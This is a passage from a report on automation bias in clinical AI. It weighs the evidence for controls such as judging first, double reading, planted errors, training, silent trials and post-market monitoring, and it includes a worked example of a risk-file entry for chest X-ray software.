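*To Trust or to Think* (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. Participants swapped ingredients to lower a meal's carbohydrates with help from a simulated AI, as described in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025). Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the most effective versions were often the ones that users found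 frustrating or cumbersome.

Forcing interventions have done less well closer to medicine. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, so the people who most need them may benefit least.

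*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nudging physicians with information about an AI's accuracy reduces automation bias. In the trial, 72 physicians received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians, the control group, saw the recommendations without any accuracy information. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

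Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in the same team's earlier trial, but the trials used different models, so a direct comparison is risky.

This test is probably the best evidence for any protective measure against automation bias, but its design favoured the light. The researchers wrote the errors deliberately, and other good models may recognise such errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green on a wrong answer and may reassure the doctor. The score also covers all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the light made physicians reject some correct advice.

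A good result in a trial may not hold in ordinary use. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six nudges in a patient record system that encouraged doctors to follow prescribing guidelines for older patients with diabetes. Adherence rose by about 5.1 percentage points in a pilot at two clinics, but the full randomised trial found no effect. The nudges did not involve AI advice, but doctors saw them on the same kind of screen.

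### Planted errors and limits on checking

Planted errors can serve as a control as well as a measurement if the software reveals the correct result after the doctor responds and before anyone acts on the wrong one. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The feedback matters because a doctor who misses an ordinary AI error may never find out.

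Planting one error in every 200 outputs adds little work, but it may not make doctors check more carefully. Planting errors more often would keep them more alert, but would also lead them to distrust a device that is usually right. The most serious risk is that a software fault lets a planted result into a patient's record. The argument for using planted errors in medicine is mostly indirect and rests on the finding that people miss rare targets.

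A hospital could instead limit how long a clinician checks outputs without a break, how many she checks in a day, or how fast she checks them. *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, a study of video from a swallowed camera, limited speed. The AI removed redundant frames, which made it easier to miss a lesion at high speed, so the researchers capped reading speed at 10 frames per second. The cap applied to all the AI-assisted readings, so the study doesn't show how many more lesions readers would have missed without it.

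Limiting the number of AI outputs each doctor checks is simple but expensive. If a department whose doctors each check 50 outputs a day capped them at 30, it would need other staff to check the remaining 20 per doctor. Without those staff, patients would wait longer. The best cap is also unknown, because the studies described earlier don't show how quickly clinicians' detection of AI errors declines.

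### Double reading and overrides

A second reader catches some of what the first misses. If two doctors each catch 60% of the software's errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reading adds nothing. The second doctor should therefore read the scan without seeing the first doctor's answer or the AI's.

AI can also replace one reader, as it did the second radiologist in the ScreenTrustCAD breast screening trial. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, this halved the independent human readings and preserved cancer detection (ratio about 1.02), but sent 38% more cases to arbitration, where clinicians settle disagreements. In another evaluation, using AI as an independent reader reduced total human readings by 41% and increased arbitration by 11%.

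However, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out that arbitration can correct an AI error only if the human readers don't share it. A manufacturer should therefore prefer a model that makes different mistakes from the clinicians, even over a slightly more accurate one that makes the same mistakes.

All of these measures depend on a doctor being able to reject the AI's answer. An override works only if the button is easy to find and the doctor is willing to press it. Clinicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) wanted to be free to ignore recommendations they thought were wrong, but they worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing, especially if the recommendation stayed in the patient's record.

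Their worry has some basis. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 282 adults judged an invented lawsuit. A radiologist had missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleed worse. When the radiologist had read the scan once, knowing about the flag, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the AI's result, only 52.9% did. (One paragraph of the article reverses this finding, but its headline and figures agree.)

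The result suggests that judging first may protect doctors legally, which would give them a reason to accept the extra work. But the mock jurors read only a short description, and a real court might decide differently.

### Labels and warnings

Information for users comes last in the ISO order because it works only if somebody reads it, remembers it and acts on it. IMDRF's working group nevertheless suggests that transparency can help with both the information risks and the interaction risks in N93. Appendix C lists what the labelling may need to contain:

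- The intended use and intended user.
- Any qualifications needed to use the device safely.
- Compatibility requirements for inputs.
- How to use the device, including any preparation.
- The populations and conditions it suits, with known limitations.
- Measured performance, overall and in subgroups.
- When to use it, and for how long.
- The conditions and data of the tests before sale.
- How to interpret the output, with known limitations and a description of the model.

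This list is reasonable for a device that people use exactly as intended, but it omits automation bias. It also leaves out how often clinicians in the manufacturer's tests followed wrong outputs, how long a proper check takes, and which skills a user must keep. The most relevant sentence is in the section on labelling, where the working group wants users to understand which risk controls are in place and what is expected of them. A manufacturer could apply it by stating, for example, that each result needs a one-minute check.

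Warning people about automation bias is easy, but most of the evidence is discouraging. Skitka's students knew the aid could fail, Lyell's medical students knew the alerts might be wrong, and experts reading chest X-rays knew the system was unreliable, yet many still followed errors. More encouragingly, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, in their reply to letters about the Polish colonoscopy study, cite a 2023 experiment by Kunar and Watson in which describing computer-aided detection as fallible helped people detect cancer. The wording and timing of a warning may matter, but a general warning can also make doctors reject correct advice.

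### Training on the AI's failures

General courses on AI have an uncertain effect. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites the earlier trial by Qazi's team as evidence that such training doesn't eliminate automation bias, but that trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes other recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors also receive such training.

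Practice on the device's own failures seems more promising in principle. A radiologist would read 30 scans, including several that the software got wrong, and then see the correct answers. She might learn that it misses thin bleeds along the skull, which is more useful than learning that "AI can make mistakes". Experts quoted by AuntMinnie want radiologists to learn about automation bias and how to evaluate AI recommendations critically, but this is a recommendation, not a tested course.

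The manufacturer has to collect examples of the device's errors for the training and replace them when it updates the model. Otherwise, doctors will learn to look for errors the device no longer makes. Training on thirty scans with ten errors could also make doctors too suspicious of the device, so hospitals should test afterwards whether doctors accept good advice from it as readily as before.

### Practice without AI

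Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice", periods of routine work or simulation with the system disabled, but don't suggest how much is enough. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. For trainees, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose periodic sessions without AI, structured assessments, and specific teaching on the flat growths that software may miss. These recommendations are all opinion, and the second letter describes the evidence behind guidelines now in preparation as scarce.

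Switching off a polyp detector for some colonoscopies may deprive patients of a benefit. If a hospital does this for 5% of its 10,000 colonoscopies a year, and the software raises the detection rate by 8 points, as in the meta-analysis that Zhou cites, 40 fewer patients a year will have an adenoma found. If the software doesn't help experienced endoscopists, as in the Norwegian trial, their patients lose nothing. A hospital should find out whether the software helps its own staff before deciding to switch it off.

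Radiologists can practise reading scans without AI while patients still get an AI check. The radiologist reads the scan first, records a provisional answer, and then sees the software's result before the report goes out. This is harder in colonoscopy, because a late alert would mean passing the camera back through the bowel. Doctors can practise on simulators or recorded videos at no risk to patients, but these don't exercise all of the skills.

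Examiners should also assess trainees' work with AI separately from their work without it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use a language model as an answer engine may stop making their own list of possible diagnoses. An examiner could ask for that list before allowing access to the model.

Greengrass argues that if software records a trainee's doubts and provisional judgements, she will probably stop recording doubts if her supervisor can use the record to grade her. Greengrass would keep this record private and test unaided ability separately at intervals. The proposal is untested, but it is hard to see how else trainees would keep the record honestly.

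### What hospitals and medical schools are doing

Some institutions have started to act on skill loss. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Its president of academic delivery warns that AI may be eroding clinical skills unnoticed. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Efforts to add AI literacy to medical curricula are also under way, and *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* suggests involving students in deciding what clinical AI should reveal.

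These measures show that hospital leaders take the problem seriously. They are not evidence that any particular measure works.

Leaders also disagree about how much clinical skill needs to be preserved. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a discussion in New York in November. Eric Poon of Duke Health said that part of the job was to work out which skills clinicians need to retain. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalled worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He said that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to, because the newer methods can handle many of those complications.

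Chehade's example is a good reason not to preserve every skill out of habit. But the old skill became less important only after surgeons had another way to deal with the complications. Hospitals still rely on doctors to catch the AI's errors, so doctors still need to be able to read a scan unaided.

### Where the controls conflict

More checking reduces over-reliance but adds to fatigue. If a doctor has to type a reason for agreeing with each of 50 outputs a day, and each reason takes 20 seconds, she spends about 17 minutes typing. Before long she will probably paste the same sentence each time. It would be better to ask for reasons only when an error could do serious harm or another check has raised doubts.

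Other controls have similar drawbacks. Letting the AI clear normal scans saves doctors' attention but gives them less practice. Recording every override helps a manufacturer find faults but may discourage doctors from overriding the AI.

Some designs avoid part of the conflict. In the CT example, the doctor could read each scan alone, and the software could send a scan to a radiologist only when its answer differs from hers. The doctor would then never have to verify a long run of correct outputs. If the doctor and the software are each wrong on 5% of scans, they disagree on at most 10%, so the radiologist rereads no more than 1,000 of the 10,000 scans. However, the radiologist won't see the scans that both get wrong. If their errors were independent, there would be about 25 of these a year, but the real number is likely to be higher because faint bleeds are hard for both.

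### Whether to drop the human check

If the AI alone does better than a doctor using it, the human check may be harming patients. The check improves results only when the errors it catches outnumber the correct outputs it spoils:

error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs wrongly overruled

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time and doctors catch 40% of its errors, so they correct 0.8% of all outputs. If they also wrongly overrule more than about 1 in 120 correct outputs, patients would get more correct answers without them. This limit becomes harder to meet as models improve. GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it in Goh's trial, and it had the highest average in the later trial by Everett's team, though not by a significant margin. *AI Consilium* (2026) warns that a strong model doesn't guarantee a better team.

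The first reply is that a physician-AI team may perform poorly because its workflow is poor. Goh's trial and the later one used the same cases and scoring. Physicians gained about 2 points from ordinary GPT-4 and 7 to 10 points from the version built for collaboration, although the AI alone performed about equally well in both trials. The trials involved different physicians, which weakens the comparison, but the results suggest that hospitals should try to fix the check before abolishing it.

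Written cases also give the AI an advantage, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to write down. If the AI had to work from an incomplete history, a doctor in the room might notice what was missing.

The formula also gives all errors equal weight. A patient may die if a clinician accepts a wrong "no bleeding found", whereas overruling a correct one may only lead to a second scan. A check that lowers average accuracy can therefore still prevent serious harm. If no humans read the scans, a hospital may also not notice when a new scanner makes the AI perform worse.

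These replies are strongest for open-ended diagnosis and weakest for narrow, high-volume tasks where the hospital eventually learns the right answer. Normal mammograms are probably the best candidate for going unread, if the hospital rereads a random sample and counts the cancers that appear between screening rounds. The hospital should still run a trial first, because the German result is a calculation, not a test of leaving mammograms unread.

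### Strength of evidence for each control

| Control | Risk addressed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Safer design** | | |
| Judging first, or AI as second reader | Over-reliance; possibly skill loss | Moderate but mixed: experiments with physicians and radiologists |
| Advice only when likely to help | Over-reliance; information overload | Weak: mainly theory |
| Whole cases to AI or clinician | Verification fatigue | Moderate for mammography, from modelling of real screening data; weak elsewhere |
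| **Protective measures** | | |
| Giving a reason before agreeing | Over-reliance | Weak and mixed: laboratory studies |
| Warning light from other models | Over-reliance | Moderate: a randomised trial with physicians, using written cases |
| Planted errors with feedback | Verification fatigue | Weak: indirect evidence and analogy |
| Limits on length, volume or speed | Verification fatigue | Weak: mainly opinion |
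| Double reading with AI as one reader | Missed findings; workload | Fairly strong for breast screening; weak elsewhere |
| Working override | Over-reliance | Weak: interviews and a mock-jury experiment |
| **Information and training** | | |
| Labelling | Misleading or incomplete information | Weak: regulators' opinion |
| Warnings about automation bias | Over-reliance | Laboratory studies, mostly unfavourable |
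| Practice on AI failures | Over-reliance and under-reliance | Weak: opinion |
| Scheduled work without AI | Skill loss | Weak: opinion |
| Separate assessment of trainees | Never-skilling | Weak: opinion |

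## Testing before sale and monitoring in use

Most of the evidence for these controls comes from other devices, so a manufacturer has to find out how clinicians behave with its own device. Tests before sale can show whether clinicians understand the device and how often they follow its errors when they first use it. Verification fatigue and skill loss may take months or years to develop, so the manufacturer has to look for them in hospitals that use the device.

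### What each test can detect before sale

| Test | What happens | Risks it can detect | Risks it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability test | Clinicians do realistic tasks with the device while observers watch | Misread outputs, missing information, disrupted workflow | Rare mistakes and slow changes |
| Silent trial | The AI runs on current patients, but clinicians don't see its output | Wrong outputs in local patients, too many alerts | Anything that depends on clinicians seeing the output |
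| Reader study | Several clinicians read the same cases with and without AI | Over-reliance and under-reliance, if the analysis separates the AI's errors from its correct outputs | Slow changes, and behaviour under an ordinary workload |
| Simulation with wrong outputs | Researchers show clinicians known errors | Over-reliance | How often errors occur in practice, and slow changes |

**Usability tests.** The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices tells manufacturers to first identify critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. Interpreting "no bleeding found" would probably be a critical task for the CT software. A device with a critical task needs formal validation of how people use it. Manufacturers of other devices may still test usability to support a risk control, but the agency wants them to decide on the protocol and the analysis in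 advance.

These tests are usually small. If a share *p* of users make a certain mistake, the chance that a test with *n* users shows it at least once is:

Chance of seeing the mistake = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test with 15 users has a 79% chance of revealing a mistake that one user in ten makes, but only a 14% chance if one user in a hundred makes it.

The review *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* suggests that testing of this kind can show whether a system is prone to automation bias or alert fatigue. This is plausible for automation bias if the test includes wrong outputs, but less so for alert fatigue, since a user is unlikely to tire of alerts in an hour.

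In June 2026 the FDA published final guidance on when manufacturers should submit usability validation data. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026), the guidance may spare some manufacturers from submitting this data. But the FDA recommends that they keep it anyway, and its inspectors may examine it more closely. In the guidance, as quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA wants "objective evidence that the risk controls remain effective". Manufacturers of AI devices should arguably collect such evidence after a model update even if the screen looks the same, because users may have learned to spot errors that the new model no longer makes.

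A **silent trial** tests the AI on current patients in the setting where the hospital plans to use it, without affecting their care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS service that ran chest X-ray software this way. Staff reviewed the results afterwards and used them to choose settings and prepare a safety case. Hiding the outputs removed any risk of automation bias, as the paper points out, but it also meant that the trial could not measure that bias.

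Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, explain that a silent trial can show how accurate a model is locally and how many alerts it would produce, but rarely whether using it improves care. The IMDRF working group nevertheless presents silent testing as a way to validate usability. Silent testing can show whether results would arrive in time to be useful, but not whether clinicians would misread them, because clinicians don't see the output during the test.

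Hospitals can also use a silent trial to measure how clinicians perform without AI. They can record how often clinicians miss the cases that the AI gets wrong, and compare this with the rate once clinicians can see its output. That comparison would be a much better measure of over-reliance than the AI's accuracy.

Associate Professor McCradden, who leads a project to develop guidance for silent trials, wants them to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports no standard method yet for silent trials. Making them mandatory would help hospitals avoid inaccurate models, but a device could pass a silent trial and still mislead its users.

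Reader studies usually use a multi-reader, multi-case design, in which each clinician reads the same set of cases with and without AI, often several weeks apart. Readers and cases both vary, so the study needs many of each, and the statistical analysis has to account for both sources of variation.

Suppose 15 radiologists use an AI to read 300 chest X-rays, 100 of which show a collapsed lung, and the AI misses 10 of those. The study produces 150 AI-assisted readings of cases the AI missed, but they all come from the same 10 X-rays. If the collapse is unusually faint in three of these, the result may reflect the difficulty of those three X-rays more than over-reliance on the AI. A manufacturer could include more of the AI's misses and report them separately, although too many would make the readers wary of the AI.

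The cases can also be too easy. The FDA's draft warns that software which rejects "low-quality" images may be rejecting difficult cases. If the manufacturer leaves those images out of the study, the results will overstate the device's performance.

**Simulation with wrong outputs** is the most direct test of over-reliance, and it puts no patient at risk. Manufacturers should preferably use errors the model has made, because invented ones may be easier or harder to notice. Some clinicians should see the same cases without AI, for the reasons given earlier.

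Even if clinicians accept none of *n* wrong outputs, their true acceptance rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ *n* (the upper 95% confidence limit). For 60 wrong outputs, that limit is 5%, or somewhat higher if only a few clinicians reviewed them.

HealthDay (2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three devices for clinical effectiveness. These figures understate the amount of testing, because manufacturers often don't register reader studies that use old scans. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices. Neither count shows how many manufacturers measured what clinicians did when the AI was wrong.

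### What N93 asks for

The IMDRF working group says it is important for manufacturers of devices that support clinical decisions to consider studies that explicitly assess the human-AI team. This advice is sensible but weak, because a manufacturer could consider such a study and decide not to run one.

For monitoring, the working group suggests logging the model's inputs, outputs and explanations, along with the time, the model version and what the user did. Manufacturers can add surveys and interviews. They should also choose performance indicators, break them down by patient group and hospital where feasible, and set thresholds in advance for starting an investigation.

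In one example, the working group says the manufacturer may want to investigate if clinicians frequently override a device even though monitoring shows that the model is performing as expected. The group gives no matching example for clinicians who hardly ever override a device, a pattern that could be more dangerous.

The suggested measures are also disappointing. Appendix B lists accuracy, precision, recall, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), the area under the curve and mean squared error. For language models, it adds coherence and perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the next word. These all assess the model alone, and although the working group also wants indicators of how well the human-AI team performs, its only example is user satisfaction.

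Low user satisfaction may be a sign of a disrupted workflow or too many alerts. But satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, because a doctor who has stopped checking the AI's output will finish sooner and may be very satisfied with the device. A manufacturer that used only the draft's examples could produce a full monitoring plan without measuring how many of the AI's errors clinicians catch.

The draft also covers withdrawing a device from use. The working group wants manufacturers to explain their plans and timelines to users, and to offer alternatives or support where applicable. The draft doesn't suggest checking whether clinicians can still do the task without the device, although any lost skill would matter most at that point.

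### Why an override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the share of outputs that clinicians reject or change. In this invented example, two departments use the same device and have the same rate:

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 18 | 4 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 2 | 16 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
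| Wrong outputs accepted | 2 | 16 |

Department A catches 90% of the errors and department B catches 20%, but a manufacturer who saw only the override rate could not tell them apart. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that close agreement with a model's risk scores is similarly ambiguous, as are the low edit rates described earlier.

A high rate is ambiguous too, because clinicians may be dismissing good advice or may have information about the patient that the model lacks. Sometimes the output is correct but useless, as when an alert recommends a treatment the patient has already had.

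To find out which explanation is right, the hospital needs to know which outputs were correct. It can ask experts to judge a sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the clinician's decision. The hospital can't assume that the clinician was right. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error explained nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the staff.

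Reviewing only the disagreements misses the most dangerous errors, which are the ones clinicians accepted. Department B has 16 of these among 980 accepted outputs, so a random sample of 100 would contain one or two. The hospital will find more if it concentrates on patients whose later scans, laboratory results or return visits show what was wrong with them.

Outcomes recorded while a device is in use can understate its accuracy when it predicts an event that treatment can prevent. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and prompt treatment prevents this in 20. Only 20 of the flagged patients then deteriorate, so the model appears to have been right about 20 patients rather than 40. A hospital that raised the alert threshold in response might prevent fewer deteriorations. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons where possible.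 Otherwise, a hospital can introduce the device in different departments at different times and compare them.

Two checks described earlier also help explain a falling override rate. Running the model on old test cases shows whether it has improved, and planting errors shows whether clinicians still catch mistakes.

### What incident reports show

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites a 2023 analysis of 266 reports on machine learning devices. Of these reports, 16% described harm and 4% near misses.

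The reports covered the period from 2015 to October 2021, and 184 concerned a single mammography device. Most described problems capturing data, such as scans that stopped halfway. The analysts classed 18 reports as problems with how people used a device, and 10 of those described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the other 248. Harm was therefore about four times as likely in reports of use problems (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

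The ratio probably exaggerates the difference. A manufacturer may have to report a scanner that breaks down even if nobody gets hurt, but people have little reason to report a misunderstanding that did no harm. The 18 reports also provide little evidence about automation bias. Eleven involved errors in operating the device, such as wrong settings, and seven involved use outside the instructions. In five of those seven, someone had a heart attack while a home heart monitor that was not designed to detect heart attacks showed a normal rhythm.

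*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to 823 devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't show whether the person reporting was a health professional. The two deaths on record were unrelated to the device. The database doesn't show how often people used each device, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it.

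*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study, found 489 reports, of which 458 were malfunctions. Only 5.2% of the devices had any reports, but the lack of reports for the rest is not good evidence that they are safe. Babic and colleagues give the example of doctors who ignore a triage tool because they find it unhelpful. These doctors are unlikely to report this as a malfunction, so under-reliance does not appear in the database.

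By August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. Usage problems were the type most often reported for the recalled devices (12 of the 43). The data show which problems people had reported for a device, not why the manufacturer recalled it, so they do not establish the researchers' conclusion that usage problems most often triggered recalls. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no reports in MAUDE or in the safety notices of 18 European countries, so reports may give no warning of a serious fault.

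Gradual skill loss is even less likely to appear in these databases. Suppose a radiologist who has used the CT software for three years misses a bleed while the software is down for maintenance. The software wasn't running, so it didn't malfunction, and one missed bleed doesn't show that her skill has declined. Babic and colleagues note that reports describe individual patients, whereas many AI problems show up only across a large group.

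Over-reliance is nearly as hard to detect. If the software's stated miss rate is 5% and a doctor accepts one of its misses, the manufacturer can say that the device performed as described, and the patient's record will probably show the miss as the doctor's error.

### Who holds the data and who is responsible

The IMDRF working group says that legal responsibility for monitoring after sale lies with the manufacturer, but that hospitals may have to collect much of the data. It wants manufacturers to consider how to share responsibilities and explain them to users. (Hospitals may have legal duties of their own, such as the EU rules described earlier.)

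| Data | Who usually holds it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Score, threshold and model version | Manufacturer | What the AI concluded and how close the decision was |
| What the user saw, clicked and changed, and when | Manufacturer, hospital or both, depending on the system | Overrides and very fast approvals |
| Final reports, later scans and outcomes | Hospital | Whether the AI and the clinician were right |
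| Staffing, workload and results without AI | Hospital | Whether tiredness or skill loss explains a change |

Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital can measure over-reliance without the other's data. From the device's logs alone, the manufacturer can tell that a doctor accepted an output, but not that the patient came back two days later with a bleed. The hospital knows about the bleed, but may not know that the manufacturer updated the model the week before. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates.

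Manufacturers and hospitals also have reasons not to look for over-reliance. A manufacturer that finds it may have to change its product, and a hospital that finds it may create evidence for a negligence claim. In some reports in the 2023 analysis, manufacturers attributed the event to the user and said the device had worked as designed. Even when that is true, the manufacturer should have considered predictable user mistakes in its risk analysis. In the 2025 benefit-risk study, public documents listed user error as a potential risk for only 4.3% of devices.

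In its draft guidance, the FDA says that if a device is safe only when users monitor its performance, the labelling should describe the monitoring tools and how to use them. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a monitoring plan can also serve as a risk control in a manufacturer's application. But monitoring reduces risk only if someone acts on the results, and it cannot protect the patients whose injuries reveal the problem.

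It would help if the manufacturer and the hospital agreed before installation on which data each side supplies, who calculates the indicators, who may see an individual clinician's results, and who can switch the device off. It is unclear how often hospitals do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership and reporting, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor AI in practice.

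### A worked risk-file entry

In this invented example, a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, 200 of which show a collapsed lung. Radiologists working alone miss 5% of these, or 10 a year. The hospital then installs software that flags collapsed lungs but misses 20 of the 200. Radiologists using the software miss 30% of the 20 it doesn't flag and 1% of the 180 it does.

| | AI misses it | AI flags it | Total |
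|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Radiologists alone miss (if 5% of each group) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Radiologists with AI miss | 6 | 1.8 | 7.8 |

Total misses fall from 10 to about 8, so the device helps overall. Misses fall from 9 to about 2 among the patients the AI flags, but rise from 1 to 6 among those it fails to flag. About five patients a year go home untreated because a radiologist relied on the software, and a risk file that recorded only the total would not show this harm.

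The figure of five assumes that the cases the AI misses are no harder for radiologists than other cases, which is unlikely. If radiologists alone would miss 4 of those 20, the software adds two misses to that group instead of five. A silent trial or a reader study could measure the real number.

The manufacturer can also work out when the device stops helping, which is when radiologists using it miss 10 patients a year, as many as they would miss alone. If they miss a share *x* of the 20, the yearly total is 20*x* + 1.8, which reaches 10 when *x* is 41%. A rise from 30% to 41% adds only about two missed patients a year, so a single hospital would be unlikely to notice it.

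As a control, the software could withhold its result until the radiologist records a provisional answer. If this halved the 30% miss rate to 15%, the yearly total would fall to 3 + 1.8, or about 5. If the extra step took five seconds each time, it would add about 28 hours to the department's work each year. The hospital would also have a log of each time a radiologist changed a provisional "collapsed lung" to "clear" after seeing the AI's result.

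| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software reports "no collapsed lung" on an X-ray that shows one |
| Sequence of events | The radiologist sees the result, looks only briefly and reports the X-ray as clear |
| Hazardous situation | The patient goes home with an untreated collapsed lung |
| Harm | Breathing failure or, in the worst case, death |
| Frequency before the control | 6 a year from the AI's misses, 7.8 in total |
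| Control | The radiologist records a provisional answer before seeing the AI's result |
| Expected frequency after the control | 3 a year from the AI's misses, 4.8 in total |
| Indicator | Share of the AI's misses that radiologists also miss, expected to be 15% |
| Trigger | Above 25% in any quarter across 20 hospitals, or any death or serious injury |
| Action | The manufacturer investigates within 30 days, and radiologists read a test set without AI |
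| Data | Hospitals supply later scans and treatments, and the manufacturer calculates the indicator |

To calculate the indicator, the hospital has to find the collapsed lungs that both the AI and the radiologist missed. There are only about three a year, so rereading 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays would have less than a one in five chance of finding one. The hospital could instead look for patients who had another chest scan or a chest drain within a week, and have an expert re-examine the first X-ray. This will overlook patients who recovered without treatment, so the true rate will be somewhat higher than the indicator.

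The trigger uses 20 hospitals because one hospital has only about five of the AI's misses in a quarter, while 20 of the same size have about 100. If the true rate stays at 15%, chance alone will push the result above 25% in fewer than 1% of quarters. If the rate has doubled to 30%, the trigger will go off in about five quarters out of six. Both figures are slightly optimistic because cases from the same hospital tend to be similar. The manufacturer should also look at each hospital separately over a longer period, since the average could hide one bad department.

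Once the trigger goes off, the test set helps to distinguish over-reliance from skill loss. The result also affects whether the hospital should switch the software off, because the 41% limit is based on radiologists missing only 10 collapsed lungs a year without it. If their unaided miss rate has risen from 5% to 8%, they would now miss 16, and switching the software off at the old limit would leave more patients untreated than keeping it on.
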